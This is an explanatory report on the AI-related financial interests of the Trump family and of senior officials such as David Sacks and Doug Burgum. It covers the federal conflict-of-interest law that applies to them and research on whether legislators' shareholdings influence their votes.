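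American Bitcoin earns its money by mining, which means running computers that compete for newly issued bitcoins. AI's growth could hurt it, since AI data centres and bitcoin mines compete for electricity. Its parent, Hut 8, has more to gain from AI. It plans a large data centre in Texas that will use Nvidia's latest systems, according to SBS News' *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation of 30 November. Owning shares in American Bitcoin gives the brothers no claim on Hut 8's profits, so they would gain directly from the Texas project only if they also owned part of Hut 8.

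Dominari's link to AI is even less direct. It earns fees by raising money for small companies and takes stakes in some of them, so it does well when investors are keen on new technology of any kind.

### 1789 Capital

Donald Trump Jr. has a more direct interest in AI through 1789 Capital, a Florida-based venture capital firm that he joined as a partner in November 2024. Its investments include Reflection AI, a start-up that develops AI models, and Crusoe, which builds data centres. The firm also owns part of SpaceX, and through it a share of xAI. Herald Economy reports that 1789 Capital has raised a $1.2 billion fund for property ventures in data centres and other digital infrastructure.

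Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to the firm in August 2026 about its growth. According to Raskin (2026), it managed about $150 million before Trump Jr. arrived and more than $3 billion by mid-2026, and its main fund had returned roughly 200%. Raskin accused the firm of profiting from political influence or inside information. His letter gives examples of government decisions that helped companies 1789 had invested in, but it does not show that anyone at the firm caused those decisions or knew of them in advance.

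A venture capital firm invests mostly other people's money. It commonly charges about 2% of a fund each year and keeps about 20% of the profits. On those terms, a $1.2 billion fund would bring the firm $24 million a year, plus $240 million if the investments doubled in value. Neither 1789's terms nor Trump Jr.'s share of the proceeds is public.

Different kinds of regulation affect the firm's investments. A law requiring safety tests or licences for frontier AI would apply directly to xAI, and perhaps to Reflection AI as its models improved. A data-centre fund depends more on planning permission, electricity and federal permits. An AI slowdown would still hurt the fund, because developers training fewer large models would need fewer data centres.

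The New York Times counted nearly a dozen links between Nvidia and the family's interests, many of them companies in which both Nvidia and 1789 had invested. 1789 replied that such overlap was natural because Nvidia was involved across the AI industry, and Nvidia said its investments were meant to expand AI infrastructure. This explains some of the overlap, since Nvidia invests so widely that any large technology investor would share some companies with it. The number of links is therefore a poor measure of how much money the family stands to make.

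1789 also said that Trump Jr. mainly handles fundraising and marketing and does not usually choose investments. Raskin quotes an earlier description on the firm's website, which gave Trump Jr.'s role as "new investment origination, capital raising and strategy", though the role may have changed since. A partner who shares in a fund's profits benefits from good investments whether or not he chose them.

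### Trump Media and nuclear power

The president has a large stake in Trump Media and Technology Group, the owner of Truth Social. In December 2025 Trump Media agreed to merge with TAE Technologies, which is trying to build nuclear-fusion power plants. The companies promoted fusion as a source of electricity for AI data centres.

The companies valued the deal at more than $6 billion, with each side's shareholders to own about half of the combined business. Trump's trust held about 41% of Trump Media, so it would own about a fifth of the combined business, worth about $1.2 billion. At that valuation, a 10% rise in the share price would add $120 million to his wealth, almost twenty times the most he could gain from a 10% rise in Nvidia. The share price has changed since, so these figures indicate the stake's rough size rather than its current value.

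The merged company needs federal licences for its power plants and could benefit from federal research money. It has a larger stake in energy policy than in rules for AI models, though it too would gain if developers kept building data centres as fast as they can.

### World Liberty Financial and MGX

The Trump family founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now a presidential envoy. The company is connected to AI through investors from the United Arab Emirates. It issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. When someone buys a token, World Liberty invests the dollar, mostly in short-term government debt, and keeps the interest.

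In May 2025 the company announced that MGX, an AI investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, would use USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Interest rates were then a little over 4%, so $2 billion in reserves would earn more than $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser and also chairs G42, the country's main AI company.

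Two weeks after the USD1 announcement, Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the US and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for one of the world's largest AI data-centre sites. According to press reports at the time, a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Biden administration had restricted such exports, partly out of concern that the technology would reach China.

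The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the financial relationship had begun earlier. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, and $187 million of the first payment was to go to Trump family entities. That $187 million is thirty times the most that Trump would gain from a 10% rise in Nvidia's share price.

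Trump said he had not known about the sale and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that neither he nor Witkoff took part in the sale and that it gave the buyer no influence over policy. No public document shows that the administration agreed to supply chips in return for either deal, and it had other reasons to do so, such as keeping the Emirates from turning to Chinese suppliers.

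World Liberty itself depends far more on cryptocurrency policy than on AI policy. For example, The New York Times reported that World Liberty's holdings briefly rose in value when Trump announced a federal crypto stockpile that would include a currency it owned. Alt5 Sigma, which the Democracy Defenders Fund also lists as AI Financial Corp, likewise depends far more on crypto policy despite its new name, because its strategy is to hold World Liberty's token.

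### Defence contracts are a different tie

Several of the sons' other investments are in companies that sell to the government. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) found that defence companies backed by the two brothers had won more than $6 billion in active or promised contracts since receiving the investments. The largest recent award involved Anduril, which makes AI-equipped weapons and in which 1789 took a stake in June 2025. In October 2026 the administration said the Navy would put $2.9 billion towards an Anduril factory for submarine parts.

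These companies would lose little from most proposals to regulate frontier AI. A rule that made OpenAI or Google test its models before release would not cancel a Navy contract or affect Vulcan Elements, a magnet manufacturer in 1789's portfolio that received a $620 million Pentagon loan. Rules on military AI might affect Anduril, but they are separate from the general safety rules that Trump has declined to impose.

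The contracts raise a different concern about whether officials favour companies that pay the president's relatives. Democrats in Congress have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. A spokesperson for the brothers denied any wrongdoing and described them as experienced business leaders who had invested in many industries for decades. Anduril has won federal contracts since 2019, long before 1789 invested in it.

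### The White House's reply

The White House says Trump plays no part in the trading. Its spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News that outside financial institutions manage all his shares and bonds in discretionary accounts, where a manager can trade without asking the client. According to Ingle, these managers use computer-based model portfolios that automatically copy recognised indexes, such as the Schwab 1000, which tracks about a thousand large US companies. He said neither Trump nor his family could direct, influence or provide input on what the managers bought or sold, or when.

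Ingle had also said in May 2026 that "there are no conflicts of interest" and that the president's assets were in a trust overseen by his children, Quartz (2026) reported. The Trump Organization said the outside institutions had "sole and exclusive authority over all investment decisions". Its spokesperson Kimberly Benza told CNBC that the arrangement was meant to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest". On the family's businesses more broadly, the White House has said that Trump and his relatives have never had a conflict of interest and never will. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of Trump, quotes and disputes that statement.

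Some of the evidence fits the explanation that the investments copied an index. Nvidia was the most valuable US company at the end of 2025, so an account that copied a broad index would hold a lot of its stock. CNBC found that Nvidia was one of Trump's three largest individual shareholdings, and that the disclosures contained no evidence that he had directed the trades.

The number of trades is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) counted 3,642 in the first three months of 2026, about 60 per trading day, worth between $220 million and $750 million. A fund that copies an index trades much less often, but wealthy investors often have managers buy an index's shares individually. The managers can then sell shares that have fallen, use the losses to reduce the investor's tax, and buy similar shares. Across several accounts, this could produce thousands of trades without anyone having a view on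 Nvidia. This would not explain the purchases of Nvidia and CoreWeave bonds, since the Schwab 1000 contains only shares, though the managers might also be copying a bond index.

For AI regulation, however, who places the trades matters less than what Trump knows about them. If he has no say over his accounts, he cannot use government information to choose shares, but he can still make a decision that raises the price of shares he already owns. Ethics officials have warned that knowing what is in the portfolio could affect a president's decisions, according to Newsday (2026).

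A blind trust is meant to prevent this. It is an arrangement in which an independent trustee manages an official's assets and the official does not know what is held. Trump's trust differs in three ways:

- Its sole trustee is Donald Trump Jr., who is his son and has AI investments of his own.
- Trump is its sole beneficiary and can revoke it, so he can take back the assets.
- He has certified that he knows what is in his portfolio, as NOTUS points out, and the disclosures he files list it.

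Eric Trump has nevertheless said that all the family's assets are in a blind trust run by major financial institutions (Liyanage, 2026, *Eric Trump Defends $750M Presidential Trades*). Outside managers may well choose the shares, but this does not make the trust blind. The president also follows the price of at least one of the shares. SBS News reports that on 26 November he told journalists he had been a little worried when Nvidia's shares fell, though a president might watch the country's most valuable company for other reasons.

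*Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post passage contrasting Trump with recent predecessors who had used blind trusts. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush did use them. Barack Obama did not, but he held mostly government debt and broad funds, so he had little to gain from a decision about any one company. The law did not require any of them to make these arrangements, and it does not require Trump to.

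### What remains unknown

Nobody outside Trump's circle knows exactly how many Nvidia shares he owns or what his accounts have done in recent weeks. The forms don't show who placed each trade, as International Business Times UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* (2026) notes, and Trump has paid fees for filing late. His managers' instructions are also private. They would show whether the accounts really follow an index and whether anyone in the family can change the strategy, even if no family member picks individual shares.

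Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia, asked Trump in August 2026 to name the managers of his accounts. In their letter, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), they pointed to purchases on 6 January of up to $1 million in Nvidia and up to $100,000 in its rival AMD, a week before the administration loosened export controls on chips from both companies. Trump had publicly announced the change for Nvidia's chip in December, before his accounts bought the shares.

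Even less is known about the sons' investments, which include the family interests with the most to gain from particular government decisions. The sons hold no government office, so they do not have to file the disclosures their father does. Listed companies such as American Bitcoin must report large shareholdings, but a private firm like 1789 Capital does not have to publish what each partner earns.

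## What stakes do other officials hold, and what does ethics law allow?

A criminal statute bars officials who work for President Trump, but not Trump himself, from taking part in government decisions that affect their own finances. An official with shares at stake can sell them, stay out of the decision or get written permission to take part. The statute doesn't cover the broadest policy decisions, however, and many senior officials have kept large investments in AI.

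### The criminal statute

The text is section 208 of the federal criminal code, which appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An executive branch official breaks it only if all of these are true:

- The official takes part "personally and substantially", for example by making the decision, recommending an outcome or giving advice.
- The decision concerns a "particular matter", a term that leaves out the most general policies.
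- The official knows that he has a financial interest in the matter, or that his spouse, minor child, general partner or employer has one.
- The matter would have a direct and predictable effect on that interest.

The last condition comes from regulations that interpret the statute, the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). The size of the gain doesn't matter under these regulations, although separate exemptions cover diversified funds and small holdings of listed shares. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the official meant to profit. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the violation was wilful.

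The statute does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, because a definition elsewhere in Title 18, also on govinfo, excludes them. Congress added that definition in 1989, but the Justice Department had already concluded in 1974 that the statute didn't cover the president, partly because it doubted that Congress could bar him from his constitutional duties. Only the president can sign or veto a bill, so he can't avoid a conflict by passing the decision to a deputy, as a cabinet secretary can.

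Prosecutors rarely use section 208. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. This may mean that most officials comply, or that violations are hard to prove.

### Particular matters and general policy

A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them. In the regulations' examples, a rule that applies only to meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a safety rule for every employer in the country is not. A bill to reform all of health care is also too broad, but a section of it that limits drug prices is narrow enough because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies.

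The Office of Government Ethics' *Identifying Particular Matters of General Applicability* adds that a matter can qualify even if it affects others beyond the industry concerned, or if officials have broad public reasons for it. But its effect on the industry must be distinct from its effect on everyone else.

By these tests, a licence for Nvidia to export chips to a named buyer is clearly a particular matter. A rule requiring every frontier developer to test its models probably is too, since it resembles the meat-packing rule. A general plan to raise economic growth is not, even if it mentions AI. The December 2025 order against state AI laws is harder to classify. It favours AI developers, but some of the laws it targets also bind a large and diverse group of AI users, including employers and landlords.

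The effect on the official's investment must also be direct. If a policy helps an official's shares only by helping the economy as a whole, the statute doesn't apply.

### Selling, stepping aside or getting a waiver

Divestiture, or selling the asset, removes the conflict most completely. Full-time officials who have to sell can apply for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest in government debt or diversified funds. Officials who would rather keep the asset can recuse themselves, which means staying out of any matter that affects it.

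An ethics waiver is written permission for an official to work on matters that affect his own financial interests. The official must first disclose the interest to whoever appointed him. That person must find, in advance and in writing, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. Members of advisory committees can get a different kind of waiver if the appointing official certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A wealthy investor can meet this second test more easily, because the interest may be substantial.

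A special government employee is a temporary official who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365. Any day on which they do more than trivial work counts towards the limit. Section 208 still applies to them, but other rules are looser. In a September letter about David Sacks, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted that private companies may pay such employees for time they spend working for the government. Special government employees can't get the certificate that postpones capital gains tax.

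Under separate rules that carry no criminal penalties, officials must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. An agency can discipline an employee who breaks them, but a cabinet secretary answers to the president.

### David Sacks

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures. He had said he wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, and special government employee status allowed this.

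The White House gave Sacks two waivers. White House counsel David Warrington signed the first, on cryptocurrency, on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That wording allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry, but not to handle a case about one company he had invested in.

Warren described the terms in a May 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies were hard to sell and made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The White House acknowledged that he could affect the value of these stakes but judged them too small to sway him.

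A small percentage of a very rich person's investments can still be a large sum. If Sacks had $1 billion in investments, 3.8% would be $38 million. Warren asked for the total and for his financial disclosure form, neither of which was public.

Loizos (2025) reported in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that the second waiver, in June 2025, covered AI. According to Axios (2025), a White House memo published that month showed that Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta. He also sold his Amazon holdings.

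In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft, and found that at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. His filings classified most of the 449 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or had AI in their names. Both descriptions could be accurate, because many software companies sold some AI feature by 2025. The Times couldn't calculate what the stakes were worth because the filings didn't give their value.

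Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". She argued in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) that they lacked objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, because they permit acts that would otherwise break the criminal statute. She told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that they gave Sacks "basically carte blanche" to influence AI policy.

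Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments for the job, "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He accused the Times of ignoring facts that didn't suit its story, and the paper stood by its reporting. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments.

His sales count in his favour, because an adviser who only wanted to profit from AI policy would have had good reason to keep his investments in xAI and Meta, which stood to gain from a lack of rules on frontier models. But selling some investments doesn't remove the conflict created by the others. The ethics office's approval is also weaker support than it sounds, because the White House makes the decision. The March waiver recorded that the office had been consulted, but not whether it agreed. Trump had fired the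 office's director a month earlier.

While he held these investments, Sacks helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws. A software start-up backed by Craft doesn't build frontier models, so it may gain little from the absence of safety tests for them. It could gain more from the removal of state rules on companies that use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions. Sacks justified the order by saying the country needs a single national framework. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of the order's main opponents, told NPR that Sacks's judgement was a "bigger problem" than his conflicts of interest.

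Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. He had not served his 130 days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

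The council can only recommend policies, but Sacks has remained influential. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A month later the Super Intelligence Force commissioned its report on AI risks from the council he co-chairs.

In July 2026, Craft, David Sacks's venture capital firm, still held investments in the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks. Craft had exited its investment in BitGo, a crypto company, earlier that year. The Times's figure of 449 is a year old and may no longer match what Sacks owns. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks'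 VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns for lighter AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft.

### Doug Burgum and public land

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made his fortune by selling a software company to Microsoft and later co-founded the investment firm Arthur Ventures. Olalde (2026) reported in the ProPublica investigation *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* that Burgum has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies through the firm.

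Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns to protect public land, used companies' marketing materials to decide which ones counted as AI companies. This makes the total hard to interpret, because a business that mainly sells accounting software would count in full if it advertised an AI assistant. The range would be much lower if it included only companies that develop AI models or run data centres.

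Burgum's ethics agreement, published by the Office of Government Ethics, required him to resign his posts at Arthur Ventures but let him keep his financial interest as a passive investor. In April 2025, Burgum (2025) disclosed selling shares in Microsoft, Visa and other companies and buying broad stock index funds. A later filing by Burgum (2025) shows that he also put more money into Arthur Ventures funds while in office, with two purchases of $100,001 to $250,000 each that August and September. Investors in such funds often commit money years before the fund collects it, so these purchases may not have been new decisions.

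Burgum leads the administration's effort to put data centres on federal land. Bot Mutiny's *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) summarises ProPublica's findings on his part in it:

- The US Geological Survey, part of his department, identified at least 91.3 million acres of public land that could potentially host data centres, an area about the size of Montana.
- Burgum met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025.
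- The Bureau of Land Management, also part of his department, is reviewing permits for about 15 data centres in six western states.
- The bureau approved its first data centre, near Boulder City in Nevada, in June 2026 by changing a permit for a solar plant. It didn't study the environmental effects, and an appeals board in the department has since paused the project and sent it back for review.

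The department called the Nevada project an example of "the growing role of public lands" in supporting new technology, according to *data center doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), an article by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the plan. The department's spokesperson told ProPublica that Burgum had met his ethics and disclosure obligations, and that any suggestion that his investments drove his decisions was "false and completely unsupported". Ethics officials at the department and the Office of Government Ethics have certified his filings, most recently Burgum (2026), which reports a further purchase in an Arthur Ventures fund.

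Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that Burgum's investments appear acceptable under the criminal statute. A permit for one data centre is a particular matter, but it would usually affect Arthur Ventures only indirectly, if the data centre added enough computing power to make AI cheaper and the firm's software companies profited from that. The case would be different if one of those companies had a contract with the project.

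The lawyers were more critical of the appearance of a conflict. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group CREW said Burgum's support for data centres on federal land was the kind of work officials should avoid under the non-criminal rules. Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer to George W. Bush, said the Bush administration would have told Burgum to recuse himself.

Burgum also had instructions to do what he is doing. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to look for federal land for data centres, so an interior secretary with no AI investments would have faced the same demand.

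Some of his colleagues have investments more directly related to the decisions in question. Steve Pearce, director of the Bureau of Land Management, promised to sell many of his AI shares but kept his investment in Titan Development, a property company that has managed land purchases for data centres. Michael Boren, the Agriculture Department undersecretary who oversees the Forest Service, reported up to $500,000 in Valar Atomics, which wants to build a data-centre complex on land controlled by Pearce's bureau. He also reported $1.5 million to $6.1 million in xAI. Both men's agencies said they had complied with all ethics requirements.

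Smaller ties are common. ProPublica's database of disclosures shows that 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses own shares in Nvidia or have another financial tie to the company. More than 320 have ties to Alphabet and more than 240 to Meta. These figures include people whose jobs have nothing to do with AI.

### Members of Congress

Members of Congress can vote on AI bills while owning AI shares, because section 208 doesn't cover them. The main restriction on them is the STOCK Act of 2012, which confirmed that the law against insider trading applies to them. It also requires them to report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, including trades by their spouses and dependent children. The usual penalty for a late report is $200. The act's reporting rules also cover the president, which is why Trump's trades are public.

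In 2022, the New York Times compared these reports with committee assignments. It found that 97 members, nearly a fifth of Congress, had reported that they or close relatives traded shares between 2019 and 2021 in companies their committees could affect. They reported more than 3,700 such trades. The findings show that conflicts of this kind were common in both parties, but they cover trades in every industry and don't measure how many members of each party own AI or chip shares today.

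Even an up-to-date count would depend on which companies count as AI companies. If Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are included, almost anyone with a portfolio of large American companies has AI shares. A count limited to chipmakers and data-centre companies would be much smaller. Neither count would include the Nvidia shares that members hold through index funds, because the forms list the fund but not what it owns.

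### What stricter rules would change

A requirement to sell would have had the most effect on Sacks and Burgum, who kept large private investments. It would also have been expensive for them, because stakes in private companies can take years to sell and buyers offer less when they know the seller has no choice. Some investors would refuse the job, and the government would lose people who understand the industry. Congress could reduce the expense by letting special government employees postpone tax on these sales, as other officials can. For Trump, selling Nvidia and buying a broad index fund would have left him with a small stake in Nvidia and no reason to favour it over other large companies.

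Blind trusts suit listed shares better than shares in private companies. Under federal law, a blind trust is "qualified" only if its trustee is independent, which would rule out Donald Trump Jr. as trustee for his father. Even with an independent trustee, the official knows what he put in until the trustee sells it. Burgum would still have known that he owned part of Arthur Ventures, and the president would still have known that he owned much of Trump Media.

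Congress could also extend section 208 to the president. Trump would then have had to sell his Nvidia shares or stay out of decisions such as the January 2026 loosening of chip export controls. A general refusal to slow AI development might still be too broad to count as a particular matter. The change also wouldn't cover his adult sons' investments unless a son was his general partner in a business, because the only relatives the statute names are a spouse and minor children.

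The constitutional objection from 1974 would remain, and the waiver system would need redesigning, because the appointing official grants waivers and nobody appoints the president. A law requiring presidents to sell certain assets would avoid the recusal problem, though opponents could still challenge it as an extra qualification for the office.

A ban on stock trading by members of Congress would have changed nothing for Sacks or Burgum. Its critics argue that it would discourage people with business experience from running, and would restrict spouses who have careers of their own. Three bills show how much the details matter:

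- The HONEST Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would ban members of Congress, presidents and vice presidents from owning individual shares. A Senate committee approved it by 8 votes to 7 in July 2025, after exempting Trump's current term from the requirement to sell.
- The Restore Trust in Congress Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in September 2025, would make members and their close families sell individual shares within 180 days. It doesn't cover the president.
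- The Stop Insider Trading Act would stop members from buying shares but let them keep those they already own, as long as they give public notice before selling. A House committee approved it in January 2026, and Trump urged Congress to pass it in his State of the Union address the next month. It doesn't cover him either.

None of the three had passed the full House or Senate by the end of February 2026. Any that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

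## Do politicians' own investments change their decisions?

Members of Congress who own shares in an industry vote for measures that help it somewhat more often than members with similar politics who own none, but nobody has shown conclusively that the shares cause the votes. Most of the evidence comes from Congress because its members report what they own, vote on the record and may legally vote on bills that affect their own investments.

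### Votes on banks and carmakers

In *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, Peterson and Grose (2020) studied five votes in the House of Representatives between 1999 and 2008. Their team recorded more than 100,000 assets from members' disclosure forms, many of which were handwritten. For each vote, they compared a member who owned none of the relevant shares with one who held a large proportion of them (one standard deviation above the average). They adjusted for party, ideology, total wealth, campaign contributions and conditions in the member's district.

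| House vote | Shares that stood to gain | Increase in the chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: let banks, investment banks and insurers combine | Citicorp and Travelers, whose merger depended on the law | 1.1 percentage points |
| 2000: loosen regulation of derivatives | Five large banks | No significant effect |
| September 2008: $700 billion bank rescue (failed) | Financial companies that had collapsed or restructured | 5 percentage points |
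| October 2008: revised bank rescue (passed) | Financial companies that had collapsed or restructured | 5 percentage points |
| December 2008: emergency loans to carmakers | General Motors and Ford | 8 percentage points |

Only the carmaker result is statistically strong. The other three increases are less than twice their standard errors, so they would not be significant at the 5% level in the usual two-sided test. The 1999 bill also passed by 362 votes to 57, which left few opponents to compare with its supporters. Peterson and Grose call their findings "associational" because nobody assigned the shares to members at random. They also cite a 1983 study by Welch and Peters that found no direct effect of farm investments on farm votes.

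In NC State University's press release, *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes For House Lawmakers*, Peterson went further, saying many legislators were more likely to vote for their own holdings than for the positions they "espouse on the campaign trail". The study adjusted for ideology but didn't compare votes with campaign positions.

Peterson suggested that members move their money into mutual funds or a blind trust. Mutual funds would give them less reason to favour one company, but they might still have an incentive to favour shareholders in general. In four of the five votes, members with more money in shares of all kinds, including mutual funds, were more likely to support the bill.

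### Telling interest from belief

Suppose a congresswoman designed computer chips for ten years before she ran for office. She believes AI will do far more good than harm, so she owns $200,000 of Nvidia shares and votes against a bill to license AI models. A colleague has no opinion about AI but owns the same shares and votes the same way to protect them. Researchers who compare members' shareholdings with their votes can't tell the two apart. If most shareholders in Congress are like the congresswoman, making them sell would hardly change the result of a vote.

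There are rival explanations besides belief. A member who watched her bank shares collapse in 2008 may have understood the crisis sooner than a colleague who owned none. Members who own shares in a company may also have other ties to it, such as donations from the company or a factory in their district.

Researchers can't randomly assign investments to members of Congress, so Tahoun and van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, looked for substitutes for random assignment. They studied the two House votes on the 2008 bank rescue, when 126 of 434 representatives had money in banks or life insurers. In September, representatives with these investments had a 67% predicted chance of voting yes, compared with 41% for those without. In October, when both parties' leaders were pressing members to vote yes, the figures were 73%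 and 54%.

They then ran several tests of whether belief could explain the gap:

- Fifty-six members had owned financial shares between 2004 and 2007 but held none at the start of 2008. If they still believed in the banks, belief alone should have made them vote like current investors. It did not: past ownership didn't predict a yes vote. However, a member who sold bank shares in 2007 may have done so because he had lost faith in banks.
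- Eighty-four members had spouses with pension plans whose value depended on investment returns. Members whose spouse's plan lost money in 2008 were about 23% likelier to support the rescue in September. A member's beliefs about banks don't determine a spouse's returns, which makes this the most persuasive test. But the sample is small, the returns cover the months after the vote as well as before it, and a loss in the family could also have taught the member how bad the crisis was.
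- Owners of financial shares did not vote consistently differently on seven other bills in 2007, including a trade agreement. This makes a general sympathy for business a less likely explanation, but not a specific belief that the country needed its banks.
- When Tahoun and van Lent matched investors with non-investors of the same party who had similar donations from banks and similar opposition among their voters, the September gap shrank to 11.6 percentage points. Matching on ideology instead of party gave 13.1.

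They also calculated that unmeasured differences between investors and other members would have to be about three and a half times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole September gap. This is reassuring only if they measured the most important differences, and belief in the banks is hard to measure.

Tahoun and van Lent concede that they cannot tell whether politicians voted out of financial interest, belief or better information. In an earlier version, *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, they had concluded that wealth rather than belief explained the votes.

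The size of the effect is uncertain too. For the same September vote, estimates range from 5 percentage points in Peterson and Grose to 26 in Tahoun and van Lent's main model. Much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. Tahoun and van Lent looked at whether a member owned shares in any of 555 financial companies, while Peterson and Grose measured how much of a member's stock portfolio was in the companies that were already in trouble.

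The rescue failed by 228 votes to 205 in September, so twelve members would have had to switch sides to pass it. By Tahoun and van Lent's figures, the 126 investors held an average of roughly $185,000 to $590,000 in financial shares. A selfish member with that much at stake would have wanted the bill to pass, but his own vote was very unlikely to decide the outcome. Belief in the bill is therefore a more convincing explanation than calculated self-interest, though owning the shares may have shaped what members noticed and whom they sympathised with.

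Investors were also more willing to go against their voters. In districts where opposition to the rescue was above the median, investors had a 76% chance of supporting it in October, compared with 44% for other members. The gap was 13 points where opposition was weaker. Investors may have defied their voters to protect their savings, or because they were convinced that the banking system was about to fail.

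Richer Dutch politicians also voted more often against fiscal legislation between about 1850 and 1920. Machielsen (2026) found this in *Democratization, Personal Wealth of Politicians and Voting Behavior*, using probate records to measure their wealth. Self-interest may explain the pattern, since they would have paid more of any tax on wealth, but they had probably also grown up among people who disliked such taxes.

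### Shares, donations and contracts

A legislator's shares could influence decisions even if he never votes on a bill that affects their value. Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, argued that such shareholdings help politicians and companies keep bargains that neither could enforce in court. A politician who owns part of a company loses money by harming it, so the company has more reason to trust him and fund his campaigns.

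In a draft of the paper, Tahoun examined the shares that members of Congress held in 642 companies between 2004 and 2007. After adjusting for factors such as company size and whether the company was based in the member's state, he found that members' stakes were about 33% larger in companies that donated to their campaigns than in companies that did not. Companies with a stronger link between donations and share ownership also received more federal contracts. Members who were under investigation for ethics problems showed no such preference for donors. In the published version, Tahoun found that when politicians sold their shares, the companies stopped donating to them and lost future contracts.

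The timing of the sales is consistent with a bargain having ended, but also with a politician selling because he saw that the company was doing badly. The contract figures are totals for each company, and federal agencies, not individual members, award most contracts. Tahoun therefore shows that shares, donations and contracts tend to go together, but not that a particular member obtained a particular contract.

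### What a tie to a leader is worth

Researchers can also look for favours in share prices. If a company's profits depend on a leader, its share price should fall when investors think he is likely to lose power.

*Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) examined six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about President Suharto's health unsettled Indonesia's stock market. A consulting firm had scored the country's largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Groups run by Suharto's children scored 5. Among 79 companies in the scored groups, shares in the better-connected ones did worse in all six episodes.

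He then estimated how share prices would have reacted if Suharto had died suddenly. For every 1% that a rumour lowered the market, a company's share price fell by about 0.28 percentage points more for each extra step on the scale. Investment bankers most often guessed that a sudden death would lower the market by 20%. In that case, each step would lower a company's share price by about 5.8 percentage points more, and a company at the top of the scale would fall about 23 points more than one at the bottom.

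Fisman acknowledged that this estimate lies far outside his data, because none of the rumours had caused close to a 20% fall. His evidence that connections mattered at all was stronger. The well-connected companies did no worse than others when Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, so they were not simply more sensitive to bad news. But when Suharto fell from power in May 1998, Fisman found no clear relationship between connections and share prices, perhaps because riots and a collapsing currency had overwhelmed other influences on prices.

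He and four co-authors later looked for the same effect in the United States. *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (Fisman, Fisman and colleagues, 2012) identified companies linked to Dick Cheney through corporate board membership. It measured how their shares responded to his heart attacks, his selection as George W. Bush's running mate, and changes in the odds of a Bush victory and of war in Iraq. In all four tests the value of the tie was "precisely estimated as zero". That precision rules out a large effect, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

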